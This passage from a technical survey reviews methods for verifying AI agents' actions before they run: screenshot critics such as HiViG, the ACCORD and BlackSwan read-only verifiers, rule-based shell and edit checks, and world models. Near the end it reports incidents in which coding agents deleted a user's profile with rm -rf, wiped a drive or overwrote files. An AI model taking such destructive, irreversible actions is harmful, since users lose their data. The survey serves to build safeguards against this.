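*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier critics do not keep track of what has happened and rely too much on the agent's description of its actions. The paper's system, HiViG, uses an 8-billion-parameter critic twice per step.

Before the agent proposes its next action, the critic compares the screenshots from before and after the last one and updates a short summary of the task so far. It might condense several clicks into "opened the Downloads folder and confirmed that the SpecialProjects folder is empty". The agent reads this summary, so it is less likely to open the same empty folder again.

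When the agent proposes a click, a program draws a red X at its coordinates on the screenshot. The critic first names whatever is under the X, then predicts what the click will do and compares that with the goal. It answers "Good" or "Bad". If the answer is "Bad", it also names one of 12 types of error, such as clicking just beside a button or ignoring a condition in the instruction, and explains the problem. The agent can then revise its action once. The critic checks only once per step, so it doesn't judge the revised action.

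HiViG marks the agent's intended click for the critic, as did the earlier GUI-Critic-R1, whose prompt refers to a translucent red circle. HiViG's training makes the mark harder to ignore by omitting the agent's description of what it intends to click from 30% of the examples. Without these omissions, success on the phone benchmark AndroidLab fell from 51.5% to 47.1%. Without the mark, success on the web benchmark WebArenaLite-v2 fell from 25.3% to 20.8%.

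*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that marks help. The method draws each candidate action on its own copy of the screenshot, and a general decision model estimates the probability that the action is right. This raised the average share of correct steps by GUI-R1-3B, a small agent, from 60.7% to 65.4% on six recorded test sets. Giving the model the click's coordinates as numbers instead of a mark achieved only part of that gain. GUI-Critic-R1 saw the same marked screenshots and reached 61.9%, so a mark is useful only to a model that can interpret it. *Bel* also reports significant gains for two other agents on live AndroidWorld tasks. But like OS-Oracle's loop, the method always executes something. If no alternative is clearly better, it keeps the agent's first choice, however low its score.

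The table shows HiViG's effect on task success for two agents, with WindowsAgentArena as the desktop benchmark.

| Agent and critic | WebArenaLite-v2 | AndroidLab | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 13.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% |
| with GUI-Critic-R1 | 13.6% | 49.3% | 34.4% |
| with HiViG | 25.3% | 51.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% |
| with GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% |
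| with HiViG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% |

Most of the gain on the web benchmark seems to come from the summary, which doesn't block any clicks. Gemini 3 Flash reached 42.9% with the summary alone, 35.1% with the click check alone, and 45.5% with both. Adding the check to the summary raised the score by 2.6 points, or four of the 154 tasks. The full system roughly doubled the time per step for Qwen3-VL-32B, from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

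On OS-Critic Bench, the critic rejected 1.9% of correct actions, but its accuracy of 59.3% implies that it also rejected only about one in five incorrect actions. Lee and colleagues call it a conservative filter and emphasise that 89.7% of its rejections were justified. That percentage depends on half of the benchmark's actions being incorrect. If an agent were wrong on 10% of steps, a little over half of the rejections would be justified.

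HiViG's training examples also raise doubts. One language model generated the wrong actions, and another filtered them. Three people compared about 50 of these actions with the recorded right ones, without knowing which was which. Their majority choice matched the label 72.3% of the time, so in more than a quarter of the pairs the majority preferred the action labeled wrong.

### A missed button and the wrong customer

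One mistake that HiViG caught shows the approach at its best. An agent stated that it would open the "Sales" menu on a shop's administration page, but its click coordinates landed on the "Catalog" icon next to it. GUI-Critic-R1 approved the click because the stated intention made sense. HiViG's critic, whose input contained everything needed to find the error, rejected the click because the X was on "Catalog".

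When an agent that had to schedule a meeting for 17:00 was about to confirm 18:00, OS-Oracle detected that the time on the screen didn't match the goal, while GPT-4o approved the click. Critics can still miss visible errors that are subtle. HiViG's critic did not flag the mistake when an agent that had to draw a red circle in Windows Paint chose dark red. A better vision model could catch such errors.

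Now suppose a user asks an agent to delete the record of Anna Berg, who has closed her account. The company has two records under that name. The agent searches for her, opens the first result and proposes clicking "Delete customer". The screenshot shows the name Anna Berg, and the X is in the middle of the correct button. But this Anna Berg is still a customer. The other one's closure request, with her customer number, is in a support ticket that the agent never opened.

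Reading the screen more accurately would not help the critic here. If the agent had opened the right record, the screen would have differed only in details such as the phone number and customer number, which the user's instruction doesn't mention, so the critic can't tell the two cases apart. If it approves 95% of correct deletions on this page, it will also approve about 95% of the wrong ones, and a stricter critic would block both. Asking the agent for another action doesn't help either, because the agent has no evidence that its choice was wrong.

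A good record of earlier steps might help. If the search results listed two Anna Bergs, HiViG's summary could mention both. But a summary that reads "found and opened Anna Berg's record" omits the second Anna Berg and presents a guess as fact. Lee and colleagues report a similar failure, in which the critic recorded that an agent had deleted an alarm when it had only hidden the alarm's settings.

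Benchmarks and training data are unlikely to expose this weakness. An expert who saw only the goal, the history, the screenshot and the proposed click would label the deletion as right. OS-Oracle's program, which can move a click to the wrong button, cannot produce a click on the right button in the wrong customer's record, because that error depends on facts outside the recording. Checking the page afterwards doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it shows "Customer deleted" whichever customer was deleted. The agent has to check another source before it clicks, for example by opening the support ticket and comparing the customer numbers.

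## BlackSwan and ACCORD: read-only checks before each write

In the example of the two Anna Bergs, reading the support ticket would have taken little time and left the environment unchanged. ACCORD and BlackSwan, two systems from 2026, run the agent's reads immediately but hold each proposed write while a verifier examines the environment with read-only probes, such as searching a mailbox or listing past orders. If the verifier rejects the write, the agent proposes another one with the new evidence in its context.

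This kind of resampling can correct mistakes that a screenshot critic cannot, because the second proposal is based on more information than the first. It also works in environments that cannot be rewound, since the probes don't change the environment.

BlackSwan and ACCORD both relied mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including email, a phone, a shop and a payment service. The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python that call the apps' 457 functions. Each task has eight automated tests on average and counts as complete only if all of them pass.

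### ACCORD looks for support

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, distinguish two reasons why an agent makes a wrong write: it never looked up a fact it needed, or it ignored a fact already in its context. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label the main cause of each of 30 failed AppWorld runs by GPT-5-mini. The agent had not looked up the necessary information in 11 runs and had overlooked information already in its context in 10.

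ACCORD's verifier is a second language-model agent that receives the proposed write, the history and the user's instruction. It first searches the history for relevant facts, then runs probes for any that are missing. It checks that the write satisfies every condition in the instruction and that a name such as "John" refers to the right person. If the verifier rejects the write, the system removes the proposal from the agent's history and adds a note about what to look up. Removing the proposal seems sensible because small models readily repeat a failed call that stays in their context.

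The verifier's instructions tell it to reject a write only if an observation reveals a conflict, and to approve if it cannot tell.

Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's $120 dinner bill among the people who attended. The invitation lists the user and three friends, so the agent proposes requesting $30 from each friend. But one of them, Tom, had sent a message that he couldn't come, so the right amount is $40 from each of the other two. A verifier that looks for evidence that supports a request can correctly confirm the total, the four names on the invitation and the division, and then approve the request. It would have rejected the request if it had read Tom's message, but it didn't need to read that message to confirm any of those facts.

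In a worked example in ACCORD's prompt, an agent is about to send $50 when the equal share is $30. The verifier does the division and rejects the payment.

ACCORD also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt, telling it to survey the apps' functions first and to read data instead of guessing its format. These instructions produced most of the improvement on AppWorld's harder split, which has 417 tasks. GPT-5-mini completed 42.0% of them without ACCORD, 60.4% with the extra instructions and 62.6% with the verifier as well, so the verifier added about nine completed tasks. It contributed more on the easier split, where success rose from 63.7% to 72.0% with the instructions and to 78.0% with both.

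Having the model review its own writes without probes lowered success on the harder split from 42.0% to 40.1%. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment.

*StateMirror* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It lists the assumptions behind a proposed tool call, such as that a file exists or a package is installed, and checks each one against the current workspace.

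### BlackSwan looks for a reason not to act

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a verifier should look for evidence against an action. Their system, BlackSwan, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper's example: any number of white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. The dinner bill is their example too, although the amounts and Tom are added here. BlackSwan would handle it as follows:

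1. The agent states what the proposed write should achieve. Here, each of the three friends should receive a request for $30, a quarter of the bill.
2. The agent lists specific ways in which the write could be wrong. Perhaps someone on the invitation didn't come, a friend has already paid, or the payment service will refuse the request.
3. The system fixes this list before the agent gathers any new evidence, so the agent can't quietly drop an awkward item later.
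4. The agent tests each suspicion, using what it has already seen or new read-only probes, and marks it as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. Tom's message confirms the first suspicion, and the payment history dismisses the second. Only sending the request can settle the third, so the agent defers it.
5. The system executes the write only if no suspicion is confirmed. In this case it withholds the write, and the agent proposes requesting $40 from each of the two friends who came. The new proposal goes through the same steps.

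The agent can list up to five suspicions per write. The prompt suggests five kinds of mistake to consider: acting on the wrong object, missing some objects, using a wrong value or function, ignoring something already present (such as items in a shopping basket), and leaving out part of the instruction. Each suspicion must refer to a specific part of the code or the task, which discourages general warnings that no probe could test.

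One language model does all of this, including proposing the write, so BlackSwan still has the problem of a verifier that shares the policy's blind spots. Real observations determine whether a suspicion is true, but the model has to generate the suspicion first.

In one AppWorld task, a user wanted to disable the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. Both systems' agents searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails and proposed deleting an alarm. Both verifiers objected that the user had asked to disable the alarms, not delete them. ACCORD's agent then disabled two alarms and proposed ending the task. Its verifier searched the inbox for "cancel", found the same two cancellations and approved. BlackSwan's list included the suspicion that someone had cancelled in different words. A search for phrases such as "cannot make" turned up a third email, with the subject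 "Skip this time?", and BlackSwan's agent disabled all three alarms.

The second published comparison counts more against ACCORD, because its verifier found the relevant item. The user asked whether they had recently returned a crescent wrench, and the agent was about to answer "no". The verifier found a returned "Adjustable Wrench" but approved the answer because the name did not contain "crescent". BlackSwan flagged that the two names might describe the same tool, and the shop's catalogue confirmed that they did. Both comparisons use selected tasks, with one run of each system.

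### Results on the harder AppWorld tasks

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Jiang and colleagues had not released the code for ACCORD, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. The unguarded agent executes every action immediately.

| System | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD as published | 69.8% | not reported |
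| ACCORD as rebuilt, one worked example in the prompt | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD as rebuilt, three worked examples | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| BlackSwan, one worked example | 84.7% | 81.5% |

With thinking on, BlackSwan leads the rebuilt ACCORD by 21.2 points when both use the same number of worked examples, and by 12.8 points when ACCORD has three. It leads ACCORD's published result by 14.9 points. The last two comparisons are probably the fairest to ACCORD, whose published description doesn't say how many examples it used. With thinking off, BlackSwan leads ACCORD with three examples by 12.2 points. The paper's headline lead of 25.2 points, also with thinking off, is over one-example ACE, a system that collects advice from training tasks.

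The published ACCORD result also started from a higher baseline. Jiang and colleagues measured 63.1% for their unguarded agent, so ACCORD gained 6.7 points in their experiment. It gained 5.1 points in the one-example reconstruction, compared with 26.3 for BlackSwan.

### Why the list has to come first

BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in several ways at once, so Oh and colleagues varied two of them separately. The verifier asked either how the write could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. It also either wrote its list before testing or formed its questions as it went along. The table shows success on the harder split with thinking off:

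| Question | List fixed before testing | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults added 5.6 points when the list was fixed in advance and only 0.1 when it wasn't. A likely reason is that a model that invents suspicions while testing them tends to choose ones that are easy to dismiss. Fixing the list added 8.9 points when the verifier was looking for faults and 3.4 when it was asked the other question.

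The version with neither feature (bottom right) reached 72.6%, compared with 48.0% for the unguarded agent, so most of BlackSwan's total gain seems to come from other parts of the design, such as making the agent read a function's documentation before calling it and match the words of the instruction to the available functions. In this experiment, combining fault-finding with a fixed list added about nine points.

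*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) provides independent evidence for deciding what to look for in advance. Language models judging agents on websites, desktops and robots tended to approve flawed behaviour and then invent reasons for it, and some verifiers detected only half of the failures. Having the model describe good behaviour before it saw what the agent had done improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

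### More rejections and more reading

BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of proof, because ACCORD approves when in doubt, while BlackSwan requires an action to survive an attempt to refute it. But BlackSwan also lets an action pass unless it confirms a suspicion. The more important difference may be that BlackSwan has to answer a list of specific doubts, which makes it look in more places.

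The record of its probes supports this explanation. In each check on failed tasks, BlackSwan made an average of 0.91 reads that the agent had not already made, while ACCORD made 0.26. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the verifier never read anything from the app where the mistake was, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's.

A rejection rate of 54.4% doesn't show how many rejections were false blocks. The action that ends the task is a better test, because the final result shows whether the agent was ready to stop. BlackSwan rejected this action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD rejected it slightly more often in successful tasks (4.1%) than in failed ones (1.8%), so its verdicts on this action were not useful.

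BlackSwan allows three new drafts after a rejection, then executes the fourth draft even if the verifier rejects it too. If every draft had the same 54.4% chance of rejection, BlackSwan would execute a rejected draft at about 9% (0.544^4) of the steps it checks. The true share could be higher, since some steps are harder than others. ACCORD also limits rejections, after which it executes whatever the agent proposes. On a real account, this has the same drawback as OS-Oracle's limit of three attempts.

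### Cost and other models

Oh and colleagues also tested other models on the harder split, with thinking turned on. The token counts include both the text a model reads and the text it writes, and are relative to the unguarded agent with the same model.

| Model | Unguarded | ACCORD (cost) | BlackSwan (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% (2.7×) | 84.7% (9.4×) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% (1.9×) | 83.5% (8.9×) |
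| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% (2.3×) | 73.9% (5.8×) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% (1.9×) | 34.8% (3.2×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% (1.8×) | 27.6% (2.3×) |

BlackSwan helped every model, while the rebuilt ACCORD made three of the five slightly worse. Only the first row averages several runs, so small differences in the other rows mean little.

At the prices used for the comparison, the unguarded Qwen3.5-27B agent cost 4.7 cents per task and BlackSwan cost 44.7 cents. The extra cost comes to about $1.50 per additional completed task. For GLM-5.3-Flash, which completes more tasks on its own, the figure is about $5.40. Reusing the computation for text the model has already read would lower both figures.

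BlackSwan checks every write the same way, even when a mistake would do little harm. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes a more selective policy, in which the agent has a limited number of probes and uses one only when the belief most in need of checking scores above a threshold. A system could also check writes more thoroughly when they are harder to undo.

The results on other benchmarks are less informative. On ALFWorld, the game of household chores, the agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time without BlackSwan, which raised this to 99.5%. On WebShop, a simulated shop, BlackSwan raised success from 38.1% to 50.8%. But the verifier's prompts for WebShop included extra facts, such as the rule that every task ends with buying exactly one product, and these may explain some of the gain.

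### Actions that nobody proposes

A verifier that checks only proposed writes cannot catch a necessary write that the agent never proposes. For example, if an agent disables two alarms correctly but forgets the third, the verifier has no incorrect write to flag. Such omissions were the most frequent error for every system in the AppWorld experiments.

To deal with this, BlackSwan treats the end of the task as a write. When the agent proposes to finish, the verifier checks which parts of the instruction are not done yet. Its ordinary checks can also detect when a write covers only some of the objects the user named, as with the alarms. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, but its final check still let the agent finish in almost four fifths of the tasks that failed.

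### Doubts that no read can settle

Some suspicions depend on what the write will do, such as whether the payment service will refuse the request or a function will behave differently from its documentation. BlackSwan defers these suspicions and executes the write. This is reasonable for disabling an alarm, which the agent can switch on again, but riskier for a bank transfer. Predicting the result might help, although the agent would not have observed it.

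*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses read-only checks after the write instead. The verifier classifies the intended change as done, not done or unknown. If a payment request times out, for example, the agent can check the payment history before retrying, which may prevent a second charge. The check cannot reverse a payment to the wrong person.

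Read-only checks cannot always resolve ambiguous instructions. If Tom missed dinner but came for dessert, no message or receipt can show whether the user counts him as an attendee. Oh and colleagues report that BlackSwan may raise the same unresolved issue against one proposal after another, which increases the cost without resolving it. They suggest treating a recurring suspicion as a reason to ask the user. As tested, BlackSwan's agent either defers the suspicion and acts or keeps rejecting drafts until it reaches the limit.

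### Telling reads from writes

Both systems must identify which actions are reads. In AppWorld this is easy because every function declares its web request type, and GET requests only retrieve information. Where functions don't declare this, ACCORD has a language model classify each one from its description.

Labels are much less dependable outside a benchmark. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services. Publishers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are optional and nothing enforces them. Of the tools examined, 26.0% had no labels. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them, and without that publisher the unlabelled share was 47.2%.

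If a system mistakes a write for a read, it runs the write without checking it. Worse, the verifier may use that write as a probe, and BlackSwan allows up to 50 probes per check. Treating every unlabelled tool as a write is safer, but the verifier then has fewer ways to gather evidence and more actions to check.

Websites are harder still, because a click isn't labeled with its effect. For the WebShop test, Oh and colleagues gave the agent separate functions for searching, viewing a product and buying, so it never had to click a button without knowing what it would do.

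### Changes between the check and the write

A probe shows the environment as it was when the probe read it. For example, just after the verifier reads Tom's first message, Tom could send another saying that he came after all.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this risk with 16 kinds of database operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When they placed a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe. But in those runs the check and the write together typically took less than a millisecond. A language model that has to finish its other probes and write out its verdicts takes much longer, so a busy environment has more time to change.

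The usual remedy is a *conditional write*, in which the database checks a condition and makes the change in a single operation. For example, the agent sends "delete this customer if the account is still marked as closed" instead of "delete this customer". In the experiments, conditional writes caused no unsafe changes of the types their conditions covered, and harmless changes did not block them. A simpler rule, which refused the write if anything in the record had changed, blocked 80% of the harmless cases. However, conditional writes did not stop any of the five additional hazards that their conditions didn't mention.

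A verifier could help write these conditions, since it dismisses each suspicion by finding a fact that must stay true. But a conditional write protects only facts that the database can check at the moment of the write. In the test with deliberately timed changes, 9.1% of writes were unsafe when permission came from a separate service. If Anna Berg's support ticket and customer record are in separate systems, she could withdraw her closure request after the verifier has read it, and the deletion would still go through.

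## Rule-based checks on shell commands and file edits

A database can test the condition of a conditional write without calling a language model. Coding agents can use similar tests on much of what they do, because they act mainly through shell commands and file edits, and a short program can compare both with the state of the machine. In *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents* (which shares its main title with the GUI-Critic-R1 paper), Althoubi (2026) measured how many mistakes such checks catch. The checks are *deterministic*, so the same action in the same environment always gets the same verdict. Checking a typical shell command takes about 2.5 milliseconds and requires no model call.

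### Clean and silent failures

Althoubi decides what each action should do before anything runs, then compares the actual effect with that target. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
- **Clean failure:** the system refuses the action, or the action changes nothing, and the agent gets an error message.
- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect wrongly and raises no error.

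A clean failure is visible to the agent and leaves the environment unchanged, so the agent can read the file again and propose another action, even in an environment that cannot be rewound. After a silent failure, the agent has no reason to try again, and later steps build on the damage. A snapshot doesn't help until the error is found. Tests might find it, but only if they cover the damaged part.

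A check that blocks actions it cannot verify turns some silent failures into visible ones that leave the environment unchanged, but it wastes a step whenever the blocked action was right.

### Three checks on a shell command

The command `grep -rn --colour TODO src` searches a folder called "src" for the word TODO. Althoubi's verifier checks three things before such a command runs:

1. **Syntax.** The shell's own parser reads the command without running it (`bash -n`). An unclosed quotation mark would fail here.
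2. **Program.** The verifier looks up whether `grep` exists on this machine, using a standard tool called `which`.
3. **Flags.** Flags are options such as `-r` that change what a program does. The verifier compares each one with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract any flags for a program, it lets the command pass.

The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth of them are valid and come from tldr, a collection of human-written example commands. The rest are altered versions, split equally among nonexistent programs, broken syntax, invalid long flags (such as a misspelled `--colour`) and invalid short flags. The full verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and blocked 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and blocked no valid ones.

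That last result reflects the benchmark's design more than agents' behavior. The two exact checks catch half of the errors because two of the four equal groups contain only the errors they look for. Althoubi describes the tests that confirmed the invalid commands as independent of the verifier, but for these two groups the tests were also `bash -n` and `which`, so the checks were almost certain to catch the errors. The valid commands had to use installed programs, which helps explain why no valid command was blocked. On a real machine, `which` can fail to find a shortcut that the user has defined, or a program that an earlier part of the same command line will install.

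All 198 false blocks from the flag check involved real flags that the extraction had missed. Althoubi lowered the false-block rate from 10.0% to 7.0% by ignoring flags with one dash and several letters, which are hard to interpret because `-xf` is two flags in `tar` but `-name` is a single flag in `find`. The detection rate stayed at 95.8%, but only because none of the benchmark's invalid flags had this form. Collecting the flags also needs care, because the extraction uses `-h` as one way to ask for help, and `shutdown -h` turns the machine off on most Linux systems.

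Althoubi recommends blocking a command only when an exact check fails, and warning the agent when a flag looks wrong. This seems right, because if 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, about two thirds of the commands the full verifier blocked would be valid. In a small test, all 42 commands from a Claude model were valid.

Most of these errors would have been clean failures anyway, since the shell reports a missing program and most programs reject a flag they don't recognise. Checking first matters more when one line contains several commands. Take this one, which should create a folder called "backup" and move every text file into it:

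`mkdri backup; for f in *.txt; do mv "$f" backup; done`

The program for creating folders is `mkdir`, so the first part fails. The shell reports the error and runs the rest of the line. Because there is no folder called "backup", each `mv` renames a file to "backup" and overwrites the previous one, so only the last file remains. The program check would reject the whole line before any file moved.

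The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a similar loss. According to the user, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to create a folder, continued as if the folder existed, and overwrote all but one of the files it was moving. The commands appear to have been valid, in which case none of the three checks would have flagged them. Althoubi suggests that a check on file operations could also confirm that a path exists, which would probably have stopped the first move.

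### Why line numbers corrupt files

A coding agent can decide on the right change and still put it in the wrong place. Suppose a web application has a function that deletes a user's account. The function occupies lines 40 to 52 of a file, and line 39 restricts it to logged-in users. The agent reads the file and writes a new version of the function. Meanwhile, a colleague adds one line at the top of the file.

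| Line | When the agent reads the file | When the edit runs |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | `@login_required` | (blank) |
| 40 | `def delete_account(request):` | `@login_required` |
| 41 | first line of the function's body | `def delete_account(request):` |
| 52 | `return redirect("/")` | second-to-last line of the body |
| 53 | (blank) | `return redirect("/")` |

The instruction "replace lines 40 to 52" now deletes the login requirement and leaves the old function's last line behind. If the new version also ends with a return statement, Python never reaches the leftover line, so the file still runs. The edit tool reports success, and the tests pass unless one checks that deleting an account requires logging in.

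An edit that quotes the old text avoids this. The system finds the 13 quoted lines at lines 41 to 53 and replaces them. If the colleague had changed one of those lines instead, the search would find nothing and the agent would get an error such as "No match found", the wording in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*. The quoted text works like the condition in a conditional write. The same tool also has a command that inserts text after a given line number without quoting anything, so a stale number can still put text in the wrong place.

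Althoubi specified the correct results of 640 edits to 224 Python files in advance, then tested the edits. In some trials, Althoubi left the file unchanged, and in others, changed its indentation or shifted its lines before the edit ran.

| How the edit finds its place | Success, file unchanged | Success, file changed | Silent failure, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
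| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate ("fuzzy") match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The 99.1% risk applies to edits made after a file has shifted by a line, not to the average edit. But shifts are common, because adding a line near the top of a file moves everything below it. Models also get line numbers wrong in files that haven't changed, and *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that they did so even when the code in the prompt had numbered lines.

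Edits that identify a function by name are safer than edits that identify it by its lines. They still changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time in unchanged files, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

### Approximate and repeated matches

Exact quoting also has a drawback, since the model has to reproduce every space. Fuzzy matching accepts text that is merely similar, which explains its high success rate in the table. It becomes dangerous when one edit has several parts, because each part quotes less text and more places in the file resemble it. Its silent failure rate then rose from 2.3% to 39.3%. Fuzzy matching never refused an edit in that test, so whenever it missed the right place, it changed the wrong one. Exact matching and unified diffs had no silent failures.

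Quoted text is also unsafe if it occurs more than once and the system takes the first match. Taking the first match raised the silent failure rate of exact matching from zero to 2.0%. The risk can be larger for other edits. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports that the quoted text appeared more than once in 11 of 97 test cases, so an edit tool that takes the first match would change the wrong place.

Existing tools differ on whether the old text must be unique in the file. Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, requires it to appear exactly once unless the agent sets the edit to replace every copy. It can still edit a file that has changed since the agent read it if the quoted text matches the current version, and it reports the other changes to the agent. The edit formats in OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-4.1 also quote the old code and omit line numbers, but the sample program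 there accepts the first match without checking for others and relies on the model to quote enough context.

A failure is clean only if the system reports it to the agent. A sample prompt in the same guide warns the model that the system always prints "Done!" after an edit, even if the edit failed, so the model has to look for warnings above that word. OpenAI's newer *Apply Patch* tells developers to return the status "failed" with a helpful message when an edit fails.

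Althoubi's own edit tool, Robust-Apply, requires a minimum amount of quoted text and first looks for a single match, either exact or differing only in spacing. If there isn't one, it accepts a fuzzy match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the second-best place by at least 0.20. If the two best places score 0.95 and 0.60, it makes the edit, but at 0.95 and 0.85 it refuses. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials. In changed files, however, it completed only 51% of single-part edits, compared with 98% for ordinary fuzzy matching, so the agent would often have to read the file again. The extra reading is worthwhile if no later check would find a misplaced edit. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) accepts looser matches. It tries nine kinds of match in turn, and two of them accept similarities as low as 0.3 and 0.5,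 although they also use the first and last quoted lines to find the place.

A short checksum can replace most of the quoted text. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Bölük (2026) describes a tool that labels each line with its number and a two- or three-character code computed from its content, such as "2:f1". The agent repeats this label to edit the line, and the tool rejects the edit if the code no longer matches. In a test on small bugs in JavaScript files, this did at least as well as quoting for most of the 16 models. To replace several lines, the agent gives only the first and last labels, so a change between them could go unnoticed. antirez, the creator of the Redis database, uses a similar format in which the agent lists the code of every line it replaces, which takes more text but lets the tool check the lines in between.

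Althoubi's file changes are artificial, and the test with real model output included only nine edits, all valid. The experiments show what happens when a file has changed, but not how often files change when agents are in real use.

### A valid command on the wrong folder

All of these checks establish whether an action can be carried out as written. They don't establish whether it is the right action. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware, in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, reported a developer's account of an agent that had to back up some files. The agent decided that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it with this command:

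`rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`

The syntax is correct, `rm` exists, and `-r` and `-f` are real flags. Together they delete everything inside a folder without asking for confirmation. But the folder held the developer's whole user profile. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* describes a similar error by Google's Antigravity, which reportedly deleted an entire drive instead of clearing a project's temporary files.

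Stricter rules can help with such extreme cases. The verifier in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a command's danger from its paths and known risky patterns, but it doesn't have access to the user's request. It could flag the deletion of a user profile, but it couldn't identify which of two ordinary project folders the user wanted to delete. That requires evidence about the task, which BlackSwan and ACCORD gather with read-only probes.

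### Putting something checkable in the action

The deletion has the same weakness as "replace lines 40 to 52": it specifies a location but not what the agent expects to find there. A backup tool could put a file with a random code in every new folder it creates, and require that code before deleting a folder. The command above would then fail without deleting anything, because the user profile would contain no such file.

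As a general rule, Althoubi recommends actions that a program can compare with the content they will change. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lets coding agents edit a program by referring to parts of its structure, so the system can check the syntax of the result before changing the file. The measured benefit was mostly lower cost. Without these edits, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but its costs rose by 38.7%.

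The same idea applies to clicks. HiViG needed a trained vision model to detect that a click meant for the "Sales" menu would land on "Catalog". If the action had included the label "Sales" as well as the coordinates, a program could have compared that label with the label of the element at that position, at least on pages that list their elements as text.

A program that requires a unique match might have helped with the two customers called Anna Berg. It would block the action "delete the customer named Anna Berg", which matches two records, and show the agent both. But it would allow a click on "Delete customer" inside one of the records, even if the agent opened that record by guessing.

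## Simulating an action's result before taking it

A program can confirm that a click will land on the button labelled "Cancel", but not what the button will do. Some agents therefore use a *world model*, which predicts the next screen or state for each candidate action. The verifier scores each predicted state by how well it serves the task, and the system executes only the action with the best score, as in the one-step lookahead for coding agents. But a wrong prediction can make the verifier misjudge an action it would have judged correctly without the prediction.

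### The first web agents with world models

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced WebDreamer, in which GPT-4o proposes actions, predicts their results and scores the predictions. Each prediction briefly describes only what will appear, disappear or change on the page. It scores 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on the right track and 0 otherwise, and these scores are averaged over several simulations. In one example, the candidate actions are opening "Office Products", opening "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The agent clicks on "Electronics" because it has the highest average score, 0.8.

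Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter world model on about 14,000 recorded actions. For each action, a program listed the page elements that had changed, and a language model turned the list into a description that the world model learned to predict. In a test on 200 tasks, the agent succeeded on 22.0% with these predictions of changes, 18.0% with no predictions, and 14.5% when the world model predicted the whole page.

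Both systems looked one step ahead. The table compares them with the policy alone and with tree search, which executes actions on the site and returns to earlier pages to try other actions. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Policy alone | With world model | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (Gu and colleagues) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live sites (Gu and colleagues) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
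| Mind2Web-Live, live sites (Gu and colleagues) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |
| WebArena (Chae and colleagues) | 13.1% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

These results are out of date, since current agents are much stronger, but they still show the tradeoff between simulating actions and trying them. Tree search did better because it saw real results, but to go back a step it had to reset the whole site and repeat the earlier actions, which nobody can do on a live shop. It also took 749 to 972 seconds per task on the three VisualWebArena sites, compared with 179 to 234 for WebDreamer.

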